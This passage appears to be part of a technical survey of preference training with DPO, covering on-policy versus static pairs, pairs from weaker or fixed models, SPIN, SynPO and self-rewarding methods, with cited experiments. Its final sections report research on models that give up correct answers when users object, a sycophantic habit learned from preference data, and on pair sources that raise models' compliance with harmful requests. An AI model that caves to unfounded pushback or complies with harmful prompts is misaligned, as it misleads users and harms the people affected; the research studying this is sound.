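pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, whereas on-policy DPO needs a total of about

$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Both methods need roughly $C(R)$ pairs before they can learn much, because at first the only answers available are the starting model's. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, offline DPO multiplies this number by $1/\varepsilon^2$, while on-policy DPO multiplies it by a logarithm. On-policy training still has a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, but that term doesn't grow when initial coverage is poor. With $C(R) = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, an error of 0.1 takes about a million pairs offline and 39,000 on-policy, ignoring constants. An error of 0.01 takes 100 million pairs offline and 250,000 on-policy.

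Under a slightly stronger condition on how coverage grows, the most efficient schedule has a large first batch to find good answers, smaller batches in the middle, and a large final batch to estimate the rewards of those answers precisely. Kim, Yun and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. Half of its pairs come from the student, and half come from a fixed design that spreads comparisons evenly over the features. This design is hard to use with a real language model because computing it requires solving a separate problem for every prompt.

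### What the speed depends on

The most important assumption is that the labels in every round follow the true preferences, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the judge ranked B above A, on-policy training would get the student to B with fewer pairs. The result is also consistent with the data processing inequality, because in each round a sound judge supplies new information about what people want.

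The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy, that the ideal policy's answers vary along every feature, that coverage improves fairly regularly as the error shrinks, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The comparison above also assumes bounded rewards, with $\beta$ of order $1/R$. Even then, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $d$, so the on-policy advantage is certain only when the target error is small enough to outweigh that factor. Real networks also change their features as they train.

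DPO can lower the expected true reward when the policy class leaves out the ideal policy, even with full coverage, unlimited pairs and exact optimization. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs such a case with three answers. Whether the reward falls depends on how often each pair of answers is compared in the data. On-policy sampling changes those frequencies, but it isn't guaranteed to improve them.

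Each round must also keep the original model as the reference. If the previous student becomes the reference, the updates compound, as they did with the fixed judge, and the student eventually always gives the single highest-scoring answer. Kim, Yun and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward scores and updates the reference each round. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a GPT-4 model and corrected for length. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A version that subtracts the reward the student has already absorbed was still improving at round 5, when it reached 44.1%. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

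On the same benchmark, on-policy DPO raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%, although the offline student scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), which tests resistance to common misconceptions. In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, while offline DPO leveled off and then declined after its first pass. The offline student was trained for five passes on the first round's pairs, so the on-policy student was trained on five times as many different labeled pairs. Some of the on-policy student's lead may therefore come from more data rather than better coverage.

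### When answers from elsewhere work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report rather different results in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy and static pairs. The static answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by a range of models. The preference model PairRM labeled all the pairs, standing in for true human preferences. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in percent.

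| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 3 times as much as static pairs did, but improved Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. After one static round, Zephyr also gained more from on-policy pairs, improving by 12.5 points with them and 3.0 with further static pairs. Phi-2 did slightly better with static pairs throughout.

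The coverage theorem doesn't rule this out. Its offline learner trains on answers from the student's starting version, while UltraFeedback's answers come from other models. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that the relevant coverage is then the coverage of those other models. If they often give good answers that Zephyr almost never gives, static pairs can replace the expensive first batch. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive post-training, so it had less to gain from static pairs.

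Sun, Li and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the student has learned little about what the judge rewards and benefits from diverse answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good answers and benefits from high-quality ones. To separate the effect of diversity from that of on-policy sampling, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a static round, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs.

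This result fits the account, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets. Zephyr's average answer grew from 824 to 1,903 characters in its first static round, but to only 1,278 in its first on-policy round. Part of what it learned from UltraFeedback may have been to write fuller answers, and the benchmark's length correction wouldn't necessarily remove that effect.

Their test for the boundary between the stages needs only four comparisons per prompt. It takes two answers from the student and two from the static dataset, and the judge compares each student answer with each static one. If the static answers win most comparisons, the developer should train on static pairs. Otherwise, the developer should use on-policy pairs.

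The justification starts from a hypothetical policy $\pi_G$ that gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$. One source of pairs is better than another if its probabilities more often rank two answers in the same order as $\pi_G$ does. These probabilities are hard to compute for a static dataset, so Sun, Li and colleagues assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other source's answers. Under that assumption, the source whose answers win more often also agrees with $\pi_G$ more often.

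The student's answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test identified the better data for all three in the first round. Across five models and three starting points for each, it was right 14 times out of 15, though four of the 15 differences were under a point. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, when its answers won 58% of comparisons but static pairs still improved it more. With a correction for length, its answers won only 46%, which suggests that the judge had favored longer answers.

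The test also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another method of training on pairs. Its result favored on-policy data for Llama-3 after a static round, but the win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. The stage it assigns depends on the static dataset and the judge as well as on the student, so a model can be in both stages at once. In practice, the test measures which source has better answers by the judge's standard. It doesn't measure diversity, which the first stage is supposed to need.

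### Pairs that are too alike

The two answers in an on-policy pair often contain the same mistake, and the judge can then only choose between two versions of it. In the three-answer example, 62% of pairs from the starting model contain two different answers, but only 4% would if the student came to give B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each.

Close pairs also produce noisy labels. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers it only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%. If the reward is 2 higher, a handful of comparisons is enough.

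*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes the problem using the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. When both answers come from the same policy, the average gap is close to zero but its variance is not, so the training signal is weak and noisy. The paper's calculation describes what happens when the two answers hardly differ in quality. It draws both answers at random and leaves out the judge's sorting, so it doesn't show that a model learns nothing from on-policy pairs.

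Their remedy is to give the student model a hint about its mistakes. The student describes an image, and an outside model compares the description with a reference answer and writes a short note on what the student got wrong, such as the color of an object. The student then answers again with the note in its prompt. The second answer becomes the chosen one and the first the rejected one. The researchers trained two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 4,000 examples. They found that the paired answers differed more than with earlier methods and that the trained models invented fewer details.

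Zhao and Li call these pairs strictly on-policy because the student wrote both answers. But the student has to learn to answer without the hint, and an answer that is likely with the hint may be very unlikely without it. The hint also brings in outside information, so the gain comes partly from the outside model and the reference answer, not only from wider contrast.

### The chosen answer matters more than the contrast

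Two 2025 analyses, which share two authors, examine what makes a pair useful. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive how one small training step changes an answer's implicit reward. DPO raises the reward if the answer wins more often against its rivals in the data than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. At the start, all implicit rewards are equal, so the policy predicts a 50% win rate for every answer. If an answer actually wins 80% of the time, its implicit reward rises until the predicted win rate reaches 80%. DPO does not directly change the implicit reward of an answer that never appears in the data.

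Real answers share words and meanings, so an update to one also affects others. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, as predicted. When they trained on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attributed this partly to interference between similar answers.

They also study a simple numerical model in which the policy is a normal distribution around a guess, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the right value. With exact updates, a starting variance of $\sigma_0^2$ and the previous policy as the reference, the error after $t$ rounds is

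$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

times its original size. This is much slower than the exponential convergence in the coverage theorem, but the two results measure different things. Here the data are unlimited and the reference moves, so the policy heads for the single best answer, and its variance shrinks by the same factor as its error. In the coverage theorem, the reference stays fixed and the error comes from having too few labels.

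In this model, pairing the best of $K$ samples with a random one can strengthen the training signal, mainly when the policy is far from the right value. The proof shows this only for an upper bound on the gradient's size. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, replacing the chosen answers with the best of several samples beat DPO on the original dataset in 52.7% of comparisons after one round and 58.6% after two.

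Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO ends up with for any labeling rule, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

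If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere and DPO training changes nothing. DPO therefore needs some contrast between them, but making bad rejected answers even worse changes the ratio mostly for answers that the model in training was unlikely to give anyway.

To test this, the researchers used a reward model to sort five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of those answers. Before this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%.

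| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by about 3 points, and changing the chosen one moved it by almost 11. Raising the quality of the chosen answer also widens its contrast with the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points with the contrast held roughly constant, while a wider contrast added 0.8 to 1.4 points with the chosen answers held fixed.

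These results seem to conflict with Zephyr's first round, where Llama-3's better answers helped less than UltraFeedback's more varied ones. A possible explanation is that Pan and colleagues drew answers at every quality level from a mixed pool of models, so the levels may have differed little in diversity.

Under their formula, the student can exceed the mean reward of the chosen answers, although they conclude that those answers effectively set a ceiling on the student. In the three-answer example, if an accurate judge picks the better of two answers and the rejected answer is a separate random sample from the starting model, the chosen answers have a mean true reward of 1.27. With $\beta = 1$, the student matches that exactly, but with $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches about 1.49, because the exponent amplifies the judge's preference for A. The student still can't learn to prefer a good answer that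 never appears among the chosen ones.

When the chosen answers are fixed and the student generates only the rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ becomes nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. A small $\beta$ gives every pair about the same weight, and the pushes against random samples from the student cancel out on average, leaving only the push towards the chosen answers. In the experiment, this kind of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same answers. The pushes don't cancel out in this way when the student generates both answers, because the rejected one is then the worse of the two rather than a random sample.

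Even a small share of on-policy answers can help if the chosen answers are good. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected answers came from the student, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain. With the high-quality answers, the student's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 58.6% to 56.7%.

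## Pairs written by weaker, stronger and earlier models

Pan and colleagues found that students learn more when the chosen answers are better. Surprisingly, a student can also improve on pairs whose answers are both worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this works when the better answer improves on the worse one in a way that would also improve the student's own answers. Preference training on such pairs can improve the student, even though fine-tuning on the better answer alone would make it worse.

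### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues' main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. In the official recipe for the next stage, models with up to 72 billion parameters write the answers and GPT-4o grades them, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the recipe's 271,000 prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller model of the same family, without using a judge to check the pairs. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

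| Chosen model (its own score) | Rejected model (its own score) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly higher than the student overall, and twice as high on competition mathematics, so the best result isn't quite a case of learning from weak data. The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models are a cleaner test. Training on them raised the student's accuracy on school mathematics from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 66.2%. But even that model scored higher than the student on competition mathematics, which accounts for more than a third of the average gain.

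Two controlled experiments tested whether the difference between the answers was responsible. In one, "quality" meant the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average, and fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it by DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1. This model made almost every word a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1.

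The other experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is tiny, but which answer in each pair is marked as preferred seems to matter.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student gained more as the quality gap widened, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains leveled off. The student got worse with two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both answers became less likely during that training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the training was suppressing answers better than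 the student's own.

Geng and colleagues also found that once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's, further improvement hardly helped. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen answer mattered far more than its contrast with the rejected one. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Pan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests chat, while most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. On AlpacaEval 2.0 alone, Geng and colleagues' students ranged from 15.8% with chosen answers from the 1.5B model to 36.1% with those from the 3B model.

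### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^\star, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Each model is a direction $\theta$ and predicts labels by the same rule, with $\theta$ in place of $\theta^\star$, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two. Accuracy falls from 100% at an angle of zero to 50% at a right angle.

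A better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label for each input, and a worse teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected one. The student raises the log-probability of the first label and lowers that of the second. Nothing happens when the teachers agree, because the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

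Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with the target. Training starts to improve the student exactly when

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to the target, and $e_v$ is the same for $v$. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second is the harm done when the update pushes the student further into its existing error. If $\kappa$ is positive and there are enough dimensions, the theorem guarantees with high probability that training raises the student's cosine by an amount of order $\kappa^2$. It also requires small steps, large enough batches and stopping at the right time.

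A two-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Let the target be $(1, 0)$ and the student $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the second coordinate is the student's error. The better teacher is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which errs in the same direction as the student but by more. The worse teacher is either $(0.28, 0.96)$ or $(0.28, -0.96)$, which are equally accurate but err in opposite directions.

| | Worse teacher errs the same way | Worse teacher errs the opposite way |
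|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of better and worse teacher | 70.5%, 59.0% | 70.5%, 59.0% |
| Difference $v$ | $(0.32, -0.16)$ | $(0.32, 1.76)$ |
| $\kappa$ | 0.19 | −0.73 |
| Student before training | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Student after adding $v$ once | 88.1% | 64.1% |
| Student after very long training | 85.2% | 55.7% |

In the first case, subtracting the worse teacher removes the error that both teachers share and slightly reverses it, which corrects the student's own error. Adding 3.75 times $v$ brings the student exactly to the target, and adding more overshoots it. In the second case, the student shares its error with the better teacher but not with the worse one, so the subtraction makes the error larger.

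With many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular, so the harmful term is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But they draw the teachers' errors at random, while real language models train on overlapping text and often on each other's output. With more than two dimensions, the better teacher may also have more of a fault that both teachers share, and the difference between them then points towards both good answers and the fault. This can't happen in the two-dimensional example when both teachers are better than chance.

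### Fixed pairs of models in practice

*Olmo 3* cites delta learning as the basis for pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, but its chosen answers came from a model stronger than the student. In the comparison for the Olmo 3 version that reasons at length before answering, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 70.3 for the student and 35.1 for Qwen3 0.6B. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the student's score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *Olmo 3* suggests that the student may have already trained on better answers than these.

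Their result therefore supports half of the hypothesis. Preference training helped the student learn from answers it could no longer benefit from imitating, but the result doesn't show that a stronger student can learn from two weaker models. The gain was also uneven, since the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The developers used only two models because few open models published their reasoning. For the version without long reasoning, they combined pairs of this kind with pairs ranked by a GPT model.

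Reusing the pairs doesn't guarantee the same gain. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on the *Olmo 3* pairs. This kind of model sends each word through only some of its parts. The first attempt left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it was before. Training succeeded only after the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's parts.

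Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report a more general problem with using a fixed pair of models. They took an existing dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a model judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a fixed pair, and treated the larger model's answer as chosen. Training on the original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while the average change across the fixed pairs was −0.1. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data.

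Their explanation is that a fixed pair lets the student predict the label from style. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one uses it in a share $p_r$. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

A rule that picks the answer with a certain feature is right when only the larger model uses that feature, and is no better than chance when both or neither do. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 70% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't help because both models still use bullet points at the same rates. If many models write the answers and a judge picks the better one by content, a model that often uses bullet points will sometimes win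 and sometimes lose, so the bias averages out unless better models really do use more bullet points.

Style was a strong clue to which model wrote an answer in their data. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on formatting features other than length, using answers to school mathematics questions. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another; chance would be 50%. During DPO, the students' implicit rewards ranked the fixed pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original pairs, but training on the fixed pairs improved the students' benchmark scores less.

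To test whether variety alone would help, Curci and colleagues took answers from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always chose the answer from the higher tier. Three of four students improved more than they had with the average fixed pair, with Gemma 2 2B's gain rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All of them still improved much less than with the original data, so the judge or the quality of the original answers probably matters too.

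The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect, because nobody varied style directly. The findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose fixed pair of models produced data that matched a judged dataset for two students. The two studies used different students, generators and prompts, and neither shows which difference explains the disagreement. A fixed pair of models can evidently work, but a developer can't assume that it will.

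### The student's earlier self as the rejected writer

An earlier version of the student is another cheap source of worse answers. In SPIN, a method from 2024, the chosen answers come from a fixed set of demonstrations and the current student writes the rejected ones. Training then repeats with the new student. Let $p$ be the distribution of the demonstrations and $\pi_t$ the current student, which also serves as the reference model. Pan and colleagues' formula for what DPO learns from independently drawn answers gives

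$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Once the student's distribution matches the demonstrations, the ratio is 1 and SPIN training changes nothing. The student then produces the same mixture of good and bad answers as the demonstrations, so its mean true reward equals theirs and does not rise further.

Suppose the demonstrations contain A, B and C from the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their mean true reward is 1.50. With $\beta = 1$, one exact update raises the student's mean true reward from 0.90 to 1.50, where it stays. With $\beta = 2$, it reaches 1.19, 1.35 and 1.43 in the first three rounds. With $\beta = 0.5$, it overshoots to 1.88 in the first round and returns to 0.90 in the second. So if training settles, it settles at the ceiling, but a single round can exceed it. Real runs take small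 steps and stop early, which makes such large swings less likely.

Pan and colleagues' comparison with supervised fine-tuning applies here too. Because the student writes only the rejected answers, each round begins much like ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so a student that has already learned all it can from them gains nothing more.

This may be why SPIN did badly as a baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had already fine-tuned the starting model on answers from the same pool as the demonstrations. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 8.7% to 5.6% after one round of SPIN, then rose to 7.1% after the second.

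### Making new demonstrations

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynPO, a method that writes new chosen answers in every round instead of reusing a fixed set. It needs a seed set of 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. The model first learns from this set to write its own prompts from three keywords. In each round, a copy of the initial model then learns to rewrite the current student's answers to the seed prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

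This copy, called the response improver, next rewrites the student's answers to 50,000 new prompts. In each new pair, the rewritten answer is chosen and the initial model's answer to the same prompt is rejected. A separate scoring model discards pairs in which the improvement is small. The initial model then trains on the remaining pairs and those from earlier rounds with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

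| Round | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 31.4 |

After four rounds of self-rewarding training, the same starting models reached 26.1% and 24.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. SynPO's average scores on a set of general benchmarks also rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points. Some of the progress from round to round may reflect the growing number of pairs. Both models' scores on Arena-Hard fell in the fourth round.

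In the method that Dong and colleagues call self-boosting, information about what a better answer looks like comes only from the seed set and the scoring model that filters the pairs. The improver learns the difference between the student's answers and GPT-4 Turbo's, then applies it to any number of new prompts. By the data processing inequality, the resulting pairs can't contain more information about what people want than the seed answers, the scoring model and the initial model together. AlpacaEval 2.0 also compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, so it may overstate the improvement if its GPT-4 judge favors answers that resemble the judge's own.

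### Holding the two answers apart

Self-rewarding training has a related problem. The current student writes both answers, so its rejected answers improve as it does. When Wang and colleagues ran four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

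They prove that this weakens the training signal. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\|\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|,$$

where $C$ depends on the pair. The left-hand side is the size of the difference that gives the DPO update its direction, so near-identical answers produce almost no update. The bound applies to any pair of similar answers, however, and can't distinguish a student that has stopped learning too soon from one that has nothing left to learn.

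Their remedy uses a past and a future version of the student. In each round, the current student and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current student grades all of them. The current student's best answer is the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model is the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these gets a higher grade, it replaces the chosen answer. The current student then trains on the upgraded pairs.

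Each round of this method involves two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.5. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and code also improved, although the researchers hadn't collected training data for those subjects.

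Keeping old answers as the rejected ones has a cost that these results don't measure. Suppose the judge did nothing, so that the chosen answer was a random one from the current student $\pi_t$ and the rejected one a random one from the initial model $\pi_0$. With the current student as the reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO would lead to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

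The ratio reflects the total change since the start, and training applies it again. The earlier judge preferred B, the pleasing but wrong answer, to A, and one update with that judge moved A, B and C from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.12, 0.81 and 0.07. Training on random answers from the new student over random answers from the old one then gives 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, the same result as if the judge had ranked a second batch. This contrast therefore repeats bad changes as readily as good ones. In the real method, the current student also grades the answers, and accurate grades could counteract the bad changes.

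### When a stronger model writes the chosen answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that training a student on chosen answers from a much better model and rejected answers from the student itself can make it less safe than using the student's own answers for both. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all fine-tuned on the same mixture of general and safety data. For each model, they built preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and trained it on them with DPO.

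They then gave each student 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of prompts for testing whether a model's safety training holds. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate was the share of replies that scored 5. The same ordering appeared across the model families:

| Attack success rate | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest | The student writes all the answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst |
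| Middle | Six or eleven models write the answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst |
| Highest | GPT-4o, a larger model or a human-chosen answer supplies the chosen side, and the student writes the rejected side |

With only 100 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was between 56% and 58% whichever method supplied the pairs.

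The training curves suggest why. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but fell slowly when the student wrote both answers. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's chosen answers from the student's rejected ones by a wide margin. Across the six students and seven kinds of data, pairs that were easier to separate tended to go with higher attack success rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the student learned to recognize which model had written an answer without having to learn what made the answer safe.

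That evidence is correlational, and pairing GPT-4o's answers directly with the student's also removes the reward model, which could explain some of the harm. The comparison between the student's own answers and those from a pool of models is fairer because a reward model ranked both. The student's own answers still worked better, perhaps partly because on-policy pairs match what the student writes.

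The formula for style suggests that this result agrees with the study by Curci and colleagues, even though they wanted more generators. If the larger model always writes the chosen answer, its habits predict the label even when they have nothing to do with quality. Using a pool of models weakens that link. If the same model writes both answers, then $p_c = p_r$ before judging, and style can predict the label only if the judge favors it.

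### Traits that no single pair shows

A student can also pick up behavior that seems unrelated to the answers in the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every tested model answered correctly, then pushed back with 11 remarks, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

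Nobody had deliberately added this behavior to the training data. Only 4% of the DPO data was multi-turn conversations. In the whole dataset, only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model abandoning a correct answer. An AI judge found that chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones did. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

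Most of the increase in how often the student gave in to users came from the half of the data written by a fixed pair of models. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the smaller model's answers, reduced the rate to 0.6%. The other half, in which a GPT model ranked answers from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the increase.

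Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. We might expect something like this from DPO because, when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. That ratio reflects every difference between the models, including how they would respond to a user's objection.

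Here the better teacher has more of a fault that both teachers share, a case that two dimensions couldn't show. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers caused less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast two kinds of answer caused at least as large an increase as DPO. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only short factual questions, so the size of the effect in larger models and ordinary conversation is unknown.

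Blank and colleagues tried filtering the data with a method that had worked against another unwanted behavior, but removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs left the rate unchanged. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to reproduce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

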